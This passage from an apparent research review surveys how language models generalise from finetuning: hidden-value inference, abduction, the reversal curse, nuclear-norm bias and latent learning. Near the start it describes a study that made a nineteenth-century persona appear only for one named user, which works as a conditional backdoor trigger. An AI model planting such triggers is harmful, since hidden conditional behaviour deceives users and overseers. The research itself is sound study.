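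In another experiment, Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from John James Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The training data didn't mention a date, but when asked about other subjects, the model began to behave as if it were in the nineteenth century.

The effect was much weaker in open models, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, strengthened it in two small ones, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4b. In their training data, all the requests for old bird names came from a user called Michael. Trained on these examples alone, the models showed a nineteenth-century persona in at most 10% of their answers to Michael's general questions. Clarke and colleagues then added 20,000 requests from users with other names, answered with birds from the same book whose names are still in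 use. The rate rose to 72% for Qwen and 77% for Gemma, but stayed low for other users.

The added examples contained nothing old-fashioned, so they must have helped by contrast. When every example has both a question about birds and the name Michael, a model can learn to answer any question about birds with old names. Once other users get modern names, the old ones must depend on Michael. Clarke and colleagues propose a statistical model along these lines.

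The inference also depends on how the model receives the evidence. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can make a model adopt some unstated personas, but that the bird names did not have this effect.

A broad change in behaviour isn't enough to show that a model has inferred a hidden cause. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of a Qwen model to favour sports teams from coastal US states and another to favour teams from the South. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both copies' political answers shifted from the original model's, but in similar ways and without a clear political direction. For example, both often rated their support for the US immigration agency ICE as 0 out of 9, while the original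 model gave 5.

Terry suggests the models may just have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. The bird-name result is better evidence of inference because the change matched what the names have in common, and Clarke and colleagues could make the change depend on the user.

### From behaviour back to its source

Abduction means inferring the explanation that best fits an observation, such as inferring rain from a wet lawn. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether a model can do this using facts in its weights. They finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of three invented chatbots, with 300 questions and answers about each. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours.

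The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked for its name. After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time. The next most common name, Axolotl, appeared less than 1% of the time. But GPT-4o called itself Pangolin 49% of the time before seeing any replies, so the evidence only strengthened an existing tendency. GPT-4o couldn't identify the other two chatbots, and seeing replies full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl". GPT-4o mini failed with all three.

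This test is weaker than the city task in one respect, because the observed behaviour is in the prompt and only the descriptions have to come from the weights. A second experiment put both in the weights. Imran and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a rising share of words that begin with vowels. The copy that had already learned about the chatbots reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while a copy without that training took seven.

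The earlier descriptions evidently made the behaviour easier to learn. It is less clear that the model had worked out which chatbot it was imitating. It called itself Axolotl more often at first, but the rate declined after the second round and fell below its starting level by the sixth, while its use of vowels kept growing. The researchers suggest that later training may have erased the name.

### Is this reasoning?

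Some readers of the original experiments objected that the models were not reasoning. They argued that a pretrained model can already answer questions about Paris, or about subtracting 176 from a number, when a prompt mentions them. In their account, a new label at first activates many of the model's existing concepts very faintly. Each training step then strengthens the link to whichever concept improves the predictions, until the label activates it reliably. The model can then name the city or describe its food using knowledge it already had.

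This objection fits the inversion result, since a concept such as "subtract 1" comes with everything the model knows about subtraction. It also explains why famous cities work better than obscure ones. Wang and colleagues found direct support for it in Gemma 3 12B, where adding just one learned vector at the code name produced much of the effect.

However, a model can learn to predict its training data without inferring the structure behind it. Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-4 was no better than GPT-3.5 at the training task for coins, mixtures or parity, yet it answered the new questions better. Wang and colleagues found that Gemma almost always failed to identify hidden functions and cities when they finetuned every layer, but could identify some when they finetuned a single well-chosen layer. Finetuning one layer probably helped by limiting the model's ability to memorise the examples.

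Whether to call this reasoning depends partly on whether the inference happens during training or when the model answers a question. Over many steps, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to encode a concept that fits thousands of documents. The model may then only have to use the learned association when someone asks a question. This differs from how a person works through evidence, but no document contained the conclusion.

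### What the inferences rule out

The simplest lookup-table account is wrong because it predicts that a model will fail these tests, having no entry to retrieve. A modified version can explain most of the results if training creates one new entry that maps the label to an existing concept, and the model uses entries from pretraining for everything else. This would also explain why a model can invert a named function but not recall a name from a description. But the modification is substantial, because the new entry contains something that the training text never stated.

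The compressor account correctly predicts that a model will find a hidden value when many documents depend on it, but not which values it will find. "Add 5" and "subtract 1" are about equally short, yet GPT-3.5 could define only one. Istanbul may have a shorter code than Ankara because people mention it more, but the evidence from thousands of distances should easily outweigh a difference of a few bits.

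The coins are an even clearer problem for the idea that models learn the best code for their training data. For a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, the models gave heads a probability of about 97%. The average cost of encoding a flip is then

−0.8 log₂ 0.97 − 0.2 log₂ 0.03 ≈ 1.05 bits

A model that treated the coin as fair would need only 1 bit, and one that had learned the true bias would need 0.72. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why the models exaggerated the bias, but they suggest that OpenAI's earlier training or its finetuning service, whose details are secret, may be responsible.

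The best evidence for the world-model account is that models used what they had inferred to answer questions about countries, food and bets. But a model that had fully identified City 50337 with Paris should put the distance between them at zero. GPT-3.5's distance estimates got worse for cities within 2,000 km of the hidden city, and when the hidden city was given by its real name. The researchers think the model had trouble producing distances outside the range it was trained on. If so, its distance answers came at least partly from patterns learned in finetuning rather than the knowledge that let it name the city.

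## Does one training bias produce both results?

Many sets of weights can fit the same training data perfectly. Gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, and researchers call this tendency its implicit bias. Two closely related papers from the University of California, Berkeley, argue that one such bias leads models to draw conclusions that no training document states and leaves them unable to reverse isolated facts.

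### Invented links spread like true ones

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, finetuned five open models on facts about 100 invented people. In one dataset, each person lived in one of five cities and spoke the language of that city. The training text gave everyone's city but gave the language of only 20 people, four from each city. The researchers then tested the models on the languages of the other 80.

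The other datasets had the same structure but linked unrelated things. For example, people born in the same country all used the same programming language, or people who played the same sport all listened to the same kind of music. In one dataset, each city had a real but wrong language, so everyone in Paris might speak German.

The score is the average position of the right answer when the model ranks ten candidates, such as the five cities and five languages. Counting starts at 0, so a perfect model scores 0 and a random ranking scores 4.5 on average. If the right answer is a language, a model that ranks all five languages first, but in random order, would score about 2.

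| Link | Gemma 2 9B | OLMo 7B | Qwen 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City and its real language | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| City and a wrong language | 0.19 | 1.33 | 4.55 | 2.10 | 1.18 |
| Country of birth and programming language | 0.19 | 0.15 | 3.63 | 1.48 | 0.77 |
| Sport and music | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.63 |

Most models extended the invented links to new people, though less reliably than the real one. Only Gemma had an average rank below 1 for all three invented links in the table. Mistral's 2.10 for wrong languages is no better than it would get by knowing only that the answer is a language. Qwen's 4.55 is so high that it must sometimes have ranked cities above the right language, but its three training runs differed widely. The scores also somewhat overstate performance, because the researchers tried six learning rates for each model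 and link and reported the one with the best test result.

The effect also appeared with real names. Huang and colleagues took 500 people from a public question-answering dataset, paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random, and gave the sport for half of the people. The five models' average ranks were between 0.68 and 3.30, while random guessing among the ten sports would average 4.5. Llama 3's result varied too much between runs to interpret.

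Huang and colleagues call the spread of invented links "hallucination", which is a fair description when a model says a real person plays a sport because of where they were born. But the inference is sound given the training data. If programming languages had nothing to do with countries, the chance that all four people in each of the five groups would share a language is (1/125)⁵, or about 3 in 100 billion. The link also makes the data easier to compress. Storing 20 people's languages one by one takes 20 × log₂ 5 ≈ 46 bits, while matching five countries to five languages takes log₂ 5! ≈ 7 bits.

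So these models will learn a link because it fits the text, whether or not it makes sense. This supports association over the idea that a model extends only relations that its earlier training supports as true. Pretraining had already linked Paris to French, and the model could use that link without any new examples, so the better scores for real languages don't show that it favours true relations. The wrong languages competed with such links, which may be why four of the five models did worse on them than on programming languages.

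### How gradient descent fills a gap

To explain the result, Huang and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer. The layer has a value matrix, which determines what the model reads from each token, and an output matrix, which turns that information into scores for the next token. If v is the vector the model reads from a token and o is the vector for a possible answer, then

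score of answer a, given person s and relation r = oₐ · vₛ + oₐ · vᵣ

Only the product of the two matrices affects the predictions, so theorists often replace them with one combined matrix. The combined matrix can represent the same predictions, but it learns differently. Huang and colleagues trained both versions on 80 symbolic people in 20 groups. In each group, one person had both facts and three had only the first. Both versions learned the training data perfectly, but only the version with two matrices also predicted the missing second facts.

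Suppose the training documents say that Anna lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. The combined matrix holds a separate number for each pair of person and answer, so training on Anna doesn't change the number for Raul and French. With two matrices, training on Anna moves the vectors for "Paris" and "French" towards her vector, and therefore towards each other. Training on Raul then moves his vector towards "Paris" and so closer to "French", which raises the score of French for Raul although no document says he speaks it. The relation's vector only selects the kind of answer, by raising all languages above all cities or all cities above all languages.

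The full proof concerns what happens late in training. Once a model gets every training answer right, gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights to make it more certain. The weights approach the pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones with the smallest sum of squared weights. With one matrix, this is the sum of the squares of its entries. With two, it is the sum of the squares of both factors, which amounts to a different measure of their product. The simplest case is a single number w made from two factors, w = uv:

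smallest possible value of (u² + v²)/2 = |w|

The minimum occurs when u and v have the same size, so the penalty on their product w is |w| rather than w². For matrices, the same argument gives the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. Each singular value is the strength of one of the separate patterns that add up to the matrix. If every row is a multiple of the same row, one pattern is enough and only one singular value is above zero.

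A small table shows why this matters. A 1 means that the training text gives the fact, and x is the score the model has to choose for itself:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

For a table of this size,

nuclear norm = √(sum of squares + 2 × |determinant|) = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

If x is 1, the two rows are identical and the nuclear norm is 2. If x is 0, the norm is √5, or about 2.24. Every other value of x gives more than 2, so a bias towards a small nuclear norm fills the gap with 1. The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is smallest when x is 0, so the gap stays empty in the combined matrix.

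The same calculation works for larger groups. With k people who have both facts and t people who have only the first, the nuclear norm is smallest when

x = √(k/t), or 1 if k is larger than t

This is the minimum gap that Huang and colleagues prove between the score of the right answer and that of any wrong one, on a scale where the gap for trained facts is at least 1. With four complete people and 16 incomplete ones, as in their finetuning experiment, the minimum is 0.5. Only the ratio of complete to incomplete people matters, so even one complete example per group is enough to make the right answer score highest. The calculation doesn't depend on what the words mean, so the model can't distinguish a real connection from an accidental one.

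The compressor account had no independent way to predict which regularities training will find. They can be predicted with the nuclear norm, though ranking regularities by nuclear norm gives a different order from ranking them by number of bits.

### The same table for a reversed fact

Ma and colleagues applied the theory to the reversal curse. Suppose that a model learns only that Alice's husband is Bob. The rows of the table are now the names in the question and the columns are the possible answers:

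| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 0 |

The singular values are 1 and |x|, so the nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest when x is 0. Putting other numbers on the diagonal doesn't lower it further. Learning the forward fact therefore doesn't lead the model to fill in the reverse one. This is why, in the first of the paper's two theorems, the one-layer model can't distinguish the right wife from the others.

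Zhu and colleagues had already proved a similar failure for a model with a combined matrix, but that model can't make the inference about Raul either. The new theorem shows that using two matrices isn't enough to reverse a fact.

Adding the sentences "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" changes the diagonal:

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | x | 1 |

This is the table for Anna and Raul with its columns swapped. Its nuclear norm is 2 if x is 1 and 2.24 if x is 0, so the bias now fills in the reverse fact. The second theorem proves this for the one-layer model.

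The filled table gives Alice and Bob equal scores when the question names Bob, so the relation must determine which scores higher, as it did with cities and languages. The proof here uses the earlier assumption that the vector for "wife" is the exact opposite of the one for "husband". Training on "husband" raises the scores of all the husbands, so "wife" automatically raises those of all the wives.

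The nuclear norm may also explain why seeing other couples in both orders helps so little. If a table consists of blocks that share no rows or columns, its nuclear norm is the sum of the blocks' norms. Reversed facts about a thousand other couples therefore leave the calculation for Alice and Bob unchanged. A general rule for reversing them would save thousands of bits but would not reduce the nuclear norm, and Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer models did fail to learn such a rule from 140 pairs. Raul's case is different because Raul and Anna share an item, Paris.

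Sharing items can't be the only factor. In the symbol experiment by Coda-Forno and colleagues, every entity appeared in 20 relations, but models trained on next-token prediction still failed on the held-out reversals.

Ma and colleagues also prove that a reversal task with identity sentences is equivalent to an OOCR task. The equivalence comes from treating "Alice's husband" and "Bob" as two separate subjects that both have the name Bob, just as Anna and Raul both live in Paris. "Alice's husband" also has a wife called Alice. A model that extends this second fact to the other subject with the same name will conclude that Bob's wife is Alice. In the one-layer model, the two tasks lead to the same minimisation problem if the vector for "name" lies midway between those for "husband" and "wife".

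### The sentences behind the 50% result

The larger test used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and 100 couples whose names the researchers had paired at random. The training data for each couple consisted of questions and answers with this content:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
- The name of Bob is Bob.

The 50% mentioned earlier is the accuracy on the test question, which asked for Bob's wife. Accuracy was nearly the same on a second dataset of parents and children.

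None of these sentences states the pairing in reverse. Only the first contains both names, and it puts Alice before Bob. The second sentence equates Alice with herself, but it also trains the model to give her name as the answer to a question about a wife. This marks Alice as one of 100 possible answers, though a guess among them would be right only 1% of the time. The sentence also provides a separate example for each couple of "wife" undoing "husband". Coda-Forno and colleagues found that masked training fixed the reversal curse only if the model sometimes had to predict the first item. Here the model has to predict Alice, but never from Bob's name.

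The second sentence also has a drawback because the answer is already in the question. A model can get it right by copying the name after "wife of", but copying would also lead it to answer that Bob's wife is Bob. Ma and colleagues tracked how often this error occurred during training. The rate rose to nearly 100% within a few steps, fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps and then slowly rose again. They think competition from copying is why accuracy stopped near 50%. Repeating the forward fact helped a lot, probably because more of the training then came from sentences that can't be answered by copying.

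Under the theory, "The name of Alice is Alice" should work as well as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", but it failed in the experiment, with copying errors reaching about 60%. The theory treats "wife of … husband" as two vectors that cancel out to mean "name". A real language model processes that phrase in its own way, and the success of the repair depended on that processing.

The experiment also needed careful tuning. The researchers kept all the sentences about a couple in the same training batch and searched for the best learning rate and weight decay. In the theory, weight decay should matter because it shrinks the squares of both factors and so favours a small nuclear norm of their product. But too much weight decay hurt accuracy, which was only 33% at the highest setting.

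### Identity sentences and joined facts

Identity sentences were originally a remedy for two-hop questions, proposed in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025). Suppose that a model learns that Russ's wife is Hay and that Hay's birthplace is Showing. The table for these facts, with the names in the question as rows, is

| | Hay | Showing |
|---|---|---|
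| Russ | 1 | x |
| Hay | y | 1 |

With x and y both at 0, the nuclear norm is 2. Raising x alone increases it, and raising both by the same amount leaves it unchanged, so the bias does not favor linking Russ to Showing. An identity sentence for Hay sets y to 1. The table then has the same form as Anna and Raul's, and the norm is smallest when x is 1.

*Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves a result of this kind for a simplified transformer. The model answers two-hop questions perfectly if it is trained with identity sentences, but otherwise can't answer them at all, however well it learns the single facts. According to the proof, this is because identity sentences align the model's internal vectors for the first item and the bridge entity, which otherwise stay almost perpendicular.

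This fits the explanation in the section on two-hop questions, where a model represented the bridge entity differently as an answer and as a cue. A sentence such as "Hay is Hay" makes the model produce Hay as the answer when Hay is the cue, which is the missing connection. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* gives much the same explanation.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues offer a more geometric explanation. A model that stores related items close together would tend to answer "Hay" when asked about Hay, because nothing is closer to an item than the item itself. If the training data contains no sentences linking an item to itself, the model can lower its loss by pushing linked items apart in some directions. This produces a zigzag in which neighbours end up far apart and items two steps away end up close together. When the researchers added a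 link from each item to itself, the zigzag usually disappeared. They suggest that this is why identity sentences help with two-hop questions.

### What finetuning adds to a large model

These proofs describe models that start with no knowledge. A pretrained model already has concepts, and finetuning may only need to connect a new name to one of them. Wang and colleagues measured what finetuning adds in Gemma 3 12B. They trained a single layer with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices whose output is added to that of the original weights. The training made the model prefer risky or safe choices, or predict facts about a city identified only by a code or about a hidden function.

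The researchers then recorded what the trained layer added at 40 positions, half from the training data and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the added vectors lay along one line, whatever the text was about. The finetuned layer was in effect adding a roughly constant steering vector, which is a vector used to steer a model's behaviour. Extracting this vector and adding it without the LoRA matrices also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. Training a vector directly worked at least as well as LoRA on the risk, cities and functions tasks.

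In the model trained to avoid risk, the words most similar to the vector included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. This supports the idea that finetuning made use of a concept the model already had. The model could then describe itself as cautious because the same vector affects both its choices and its words.

The explanation has limits. In the city and function tasks, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only at the code name, so the model still had to link that name to the concept, and the vectors had no readable meaning. A vector trained to make "City 12345" behave like London had little in common with the difference between the model's own vectors for "London" and "City 12345", and separate training runs produced quite different vectors. Training can evidently lead the model to the same conclusion in several ways.

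A constant vector is about the simplest change that finetuning can make, since it adds only one pattern. LoRA also trains a product of two matrices, the same arrangement that produces the nuclear-norm bias in the theory. That bias might explain why finetuning learns a constant vector, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Which facts a model can build on

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, show that association works better for some kinds of facts a model knows than for others, so it doesn't depend only on the training examples. They took relations that models already knew, such as the continent of a place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They finetuned the models on the labels of some places, such as Paris, and asked for the labels of others, such as Munich. The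 training text presented the labels as emblems in a novel and never mentioned continents.

To get Munich right, the model has to use its own knowledge that Munich and Paris are on the same continent. The researchers tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion weights on 70 relations. Every model learned its training labels perfectly, but how well it extended them varied greatly across relations.

The best predictor of a model's success on new items was how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's internal vectors before finetuning. Within each model, the correlation between the two was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how often the items occurred in pretraining text, and the numbers of items and answers. A model could therefore recall a set of facts well and still fail on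 new items that depended on them.

The model's mistakes followed the same pattern. If it gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, Asia was more likely to be among the probe's top answers for Munich than among the pretrained model's own top answers.

This partly agrees with the one-layer theory. In a linear model, a training step that makes "crab" more likely after Paris also makes it more likely after Munich, by an amount that depends on how similar the two cities' vectors are. If a model represents continents linearly, the vectors for all European places share a component, so training on one place can make the label more likely for the others. But the theory can't predict which relations a large model will store this way, because pretraining determines that.

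### Where the new fact is stored, and when

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, propose a more detailed mechanism with three groups of components. When a model that has learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo is asked what language people speak in his city, upstream components recognise the name, "informative" components supply the new fact from their changed weights, and downstream components get from Tokyo to Japanese. Finetuning needs to change only the informative components, but the other two groups must already exist.

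They tested this on OLMo 7B with two kinds of question. The new fact was the first step in one kind, as with John Doe's language, and the second step in the other. For instance, the model learned that John Doe was the mayor of Tokyo and had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple. During finetuning, they kept some of the 32 layers fixed. The scores are again average ranks, so lower is better.

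| Layers kept fixed | New fact is the first step | New fact is the second step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no finetuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly in every version except the last. Ordinary finetuning therefore seems to store a fact in both early and late layers, and each copy supports a different inference. This is good evidence for the earlier suggestion about small transformers, that a model needs a separate copy of a fact for each step at which it can use it.

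The last column also covers a combination that Balesni and colleagues did not test, in which the first fact is real and the second is invented. This was harder than the opposite order but clearly possible, at least when the model only had to rank a list of answers. Large pretrained models therefore seem less limited here than small models trained from scratch, which could not use a fact as the second step if it had appeared only on its own.

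Feng and colleagues think the downstream parts form when a model reads a consequence of a fact it already knows. The model can then lower its loss by using the stored fact, whereas without that fact it could only memorise the consequence. If so, the order of training should matter. To test this, they assigned an animal to each city and invented two verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". One copy of the model learned the facts first, another learned the consequences first and a third learned both together. All three copies learned their training sentences.

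The researchers then taught each copy "dax" facts about new people and tested the matching "wug" statements. The copy that had learned the consequences first did much worse than the other two, and they found the same effect in Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2. That copy still improved a little, which the researchers can't explain.

They also moved the link from one model to another. They took a model that had learned the facts, trained it on the consequences, and calculated how its weights had changed. They then added that change to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The copy favoured the animals that matched the new cities, whose average rank improved from 9.13 to 1.13. If the change had contained only a list of people and their animals, the copy would have given the original animals. When the change came from a model trained on the consequences alone, the rank was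 8.38. The original animals also moved up, to 3.30, so the model had learned a general rule and memorised some of the individual cases.

The order effect is a problem for the one-layer theory, in which the final weights depend on which facts are in the training data and not on their order. Huang and colleagues avoided the issue in their finetuning experiments by using all the data in every training step.

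### What association does with a denial

A purely associative model should have trouble with negation. In the one-layer model, one part of a score depends on the person and another part depends on the relation. Suppose the model trains on "Raul does not live in Paris" and on similar sentences that rule out other cities for other people. The relation's part is the same for everyone, so the model can learn to predict "Paris" for Raul only by strengthening the link between Raul and Paris. That link also counts when someone asks where Raul does live, so training on the denial would make the model more likely to answer "Paris".

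Large models are not this simple, but they do handle negation poorly. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked recent models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" In 37% to 71% of cases, the models gave the same answer with the "not" as without it. The researchers found components in the models that suppress the original answer and others that promote a default alternative of the same kind, such as Paris.

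So these models have some mechanism for negation, which the one-layer model lacks, but it often fails. The experiment tested a "not" in the prompt, where the model has to reject a fact it already knows. It doesn't show what a model stores when the "not" is in its training text. A model could handle negation well in a question and still learn the wrong thing from a denial, because training rewards it only for predicting the next words.

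### How far to trust the one-layer theory

The theory fits the broad pattern of results and explains why a few examples are enough to spread a link, why invented links spread as well as real ones, and why an isolated fact doesn't reverse. It also led to a fix that works in a real language model, but only after rewording. In a one-layer model, a single training bias can produce both results.

The case is much weaker for large models. The proofs for two matrices assume that attention is fixed and that each name is one token. The one-token assumption may matter, since the identity-sentence repair worked far less well for longer names. Huang and colleagues prove a result with trainable attention only for the combined matrix, and that result confirms the failure.

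Noroozizadeh and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The theory compares ways of filling a gap in a very shallow model, but a deeper model can store facts in two ways, as a lookup table or as an organised arrangement of related vectors. They argue that analyses like that of Huang and colleagues don't capture the competition between the two. In their networks, the weights for the lookup table were at most about twice as large as those for the organised arrangement, and in some cases they were equal. The organised arrangement also appeared when they switched off weight decay. A preference for small weights therefore can't easily explain why the networks learned it instead of the table.

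The large differences between models support the same conclusion. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2 had the same training data and both have separate value and output matrices, yet Gemma learned the link between countries and programming languages almost perfectly while Qwen hardly learned it. The bias may be present in both models, but some other factor determined how much it affected the results.

An easy test would be to add more people whose country is known but whose programming language isn't. If only the ratio of complete to incomplete examples matters, this should weaken the inference about all of them. With four complete examples per group and 1,600 incomplete ones, the guaranteed gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05. A model that had learned a rule for inferring programming language from country should be unaffected.

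## Is the reverse fact missing, or stored but out of reach?

When a model can't name a film's director, its weights may contain no link from the film to her name, or they may store the link in a form that the question doesn't reach. Some evidence so far points to a missing link. After training in one order, GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a random one when tested in the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues also found little sign that repaired models use a single record for both directions.

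But models often succeed with help. They can reverse a fact when it appears in the prompt, pick the right name from a list, and sometimes find the name by reasoning in writing. Whether this means they had stored the reverse fact depends on what information the help provides.

### The same documents in the prompt and in training

Lampinen and colleagues compared putting documents in the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash with finetuning the model on the same documents and leaving them out of the prompt. They then checked which of several answers the model assigned the highest probability, without showing it the options.

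One test used Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and offered a choice of four names, one of them correct. Gemini chose correctly almost every time when the documents were in its prompt, but almost never after finetuning, when guessing would have scored 25%. The finetuned model always chose names it had been trained to produce, which supports the earlier suggestion about why GPT-3 scored below chance.

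Finetuning did better on deduction. The model had to conclude that all troff are yomp from "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". It scored above chance after finetuning, but well below its score when the sentences were in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues think a model can solve some of these problems by association, because training on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more likely. The same association would give a wrong answer if the sentences began with "some".

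The finetuned model also reversed some facts in the larger hierarchy of renamed animals and objects, where the training text contained other clues to the answer. For example, having read that eagles have wings helps a model infer from "birds include eagles" that eagles are a type of bird. Putting the documents in the prompt still worked better, even though the researchers fitted in only an eighth of them for their largest datasets. But it hardly helped with categories about which the documents gave just one fact.

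The experiments used only one model, and the advantage of putting facts in the prompt may depend on the wording. In a preliminary test, Gemini got worse at reversing facts in the prompt when nonsense words replaced the celebrities' names.

These results don't show what finetuning stored. Gemini had never trained on the invented celebrities, so it must have used a general skill to reverse the facts in its prompt.

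Lampinen and colleagues also used that skill to improve finetuning. They had a model write down what followed from the documents in its prompt, including reversed statements, and added the results to the training data. This often raised scores above those for the prompt alone. But *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* found that the benefit didn't extend to a second set of facts that had no such additions. The extra training seems to have taught the model particular reversed facts, but not a general way to reverse others.

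### What rats learn in a maze

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, treat the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure. The term "latent learning" comes from experiments on rats that Blodgett reported in 1929 and Tolman developed in 1948. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later returned them to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the food or water, which showed that they had learned where it was before they had any use for the information.

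Latent learning means learning something that isn't needed for the current task but may be useful later. A language model that trains on "Plato taught Aristotle" gets explicit practice at producing "Aristotle" after "Plato taught". The sentence also contains the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", but only as latent information, because predicting the sentence never requires that answer. *Latent learning* predicts the following results:

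| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence seen only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Right | Right |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Right | Wrong |

Small transformers trained from scratch on arbitrary symbols recalled facts in the direction they were trained on and could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but they scored close to zero when they had to reverse a fact from memory.

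Another test in the paper shows the same failure without reversal. The researchers made 4,096 codebooks, each assigning output symbols to 40 input symbols. The training text contained the codebooks' definitions and messages encoded with them. For some codebooks, certain pairs of symbols appeared in the definition but never in the messages that trained the model to encode. The model could recite these pairs when given the codebook's name, and could use them when the definition was in the prompt, but it couldn't use them to encode a message from memory.

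The model could reproduce the pairs, so they were stored in its weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found a similar problem with months of birth. Their model could output everyone's birth month with 100% accuracy, but after 25,000 practice questions it still couldn't classify the month of someone not in those questions as even or odd unless it wrote the month first.

So models can store a fact and be unable to use it in a different task. This makes it plausible that reverse facts are also stored but out of reach. However, the codebook model could produce the exact pair it needed, while a model with the reversal curse can produce only the forward fact.

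### What retrieval gives back

If a model can use text in its prompt, an obvious fix is to retrieve the original document and put it there. *Latent learning* tested this with "oracle" retrieval, in which the experimenters choose the documents. During both training and testing, they supplied at least one relevant document, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. The models then did very well on the held-out reversals and codebook pairs. Supplying only irrelevant documents didn't help with reversal, so extra text alone can't explain the improvement.

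The study also included a simulated version of the rat experiment. An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze, and often passed the other five without ever having to look for them. Retrieving records of earlier trips made it significantly better at finding those five, though still far from perfect. In one version, the agent had a lot of help because the retrieved trips had to include the object and start near the agent's current position.

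The models also needed training to use what they retrieved. In the symbol experiment, an eighth of the training sequences contained both a fact and its reverse. Without these sequences, the model with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. A model therefore has to learn how to reverse a fact in its prompt, and documents that state facts in both orders are good training data for this.

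The way training works explains why it teaches this skill for facts in the prompt but not for facts in the weights. Suppose a document says "A is B" and later mentions B and then A. When the model predicts the later A, training can adjust how the model processes the earlier sentence, because both are part of the same calculation. If the two statements are in separate documents, the model has already stored the first by the time it processes the second. Ordinary training doesn't go back and adjust how the model stored the first statement to make the second easier to predict.

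This also supports the compressor account. *Latent learning* suggests that models use information in context flexibly because doing so compresses their training text better. Reversing facts across documents could improve compression just as much, but gradient descent can find the improvement much more directly within a single document.

Retrieval is a practical fix, partly because text search doesn't depend on the order in which a fact is stated. A search for a film's title can find a sentence that begins with the director's name. But a real system has to pick the right document out of many, a problem the oracle avoids.

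Retrieval is much weaker evidence about storage. It gives the model the forward fact again as text in its context, and the model reverses it there. This shows that the model can reverse a fact it is given, but not that the weights held the reverse fact, or even the forward one, since the same method should work for a document the model has never trained on.

### Why finetuning can still beat the prompt

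*Connecting the Dots* found the opposite result, that finetuning worked better than prompting for inferring hidden values. But its tasks required a model to combine many weak clues, while reversal requires it to use one specific fact in a new way.

The approximation used earlier for a single training step can be extended to many documents:

change in test loss ≈ −η Σ (gradient of loss on document i · gradient of test loss)

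In the coin task, each flip changes the weights slightly. If a push towards heads counts as +1 and a push towards tails as −1, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time gives an average total of 0.6n after n flips, with a standard deviation of 0.8√n. After one flip, the random variation (0.8) is larger than the signal (0.6), but after 100 flips the signal is 60 and the variation only 8. The weights can thus accumulate evidence that no single document contains, and this evidence can affect the answer to the test question because the question names the same coin.

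In the reversal test, each name-first sentence adds roughly zero to the sum, so a hundred paraphrases also add roughly zero, which is what Berglund and colleagues found.

When the information is in the prompt instead of the training data, reversing a fact is easier than judging a coin's bias, because the model only has to find one sentence and read it. Judging the coin requires weighing hundreds of flips at once, which GPT-3.5 essentially failed to do.

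Training also rewards a model for inferring the hidden values, so they weren't latent in the sense of the rat experiments. Knowing that City 50337 is Paris helps the model predict the next distance in its training data, whereas knowing who taught Aristotle doesn't help it complete "Plato taught".

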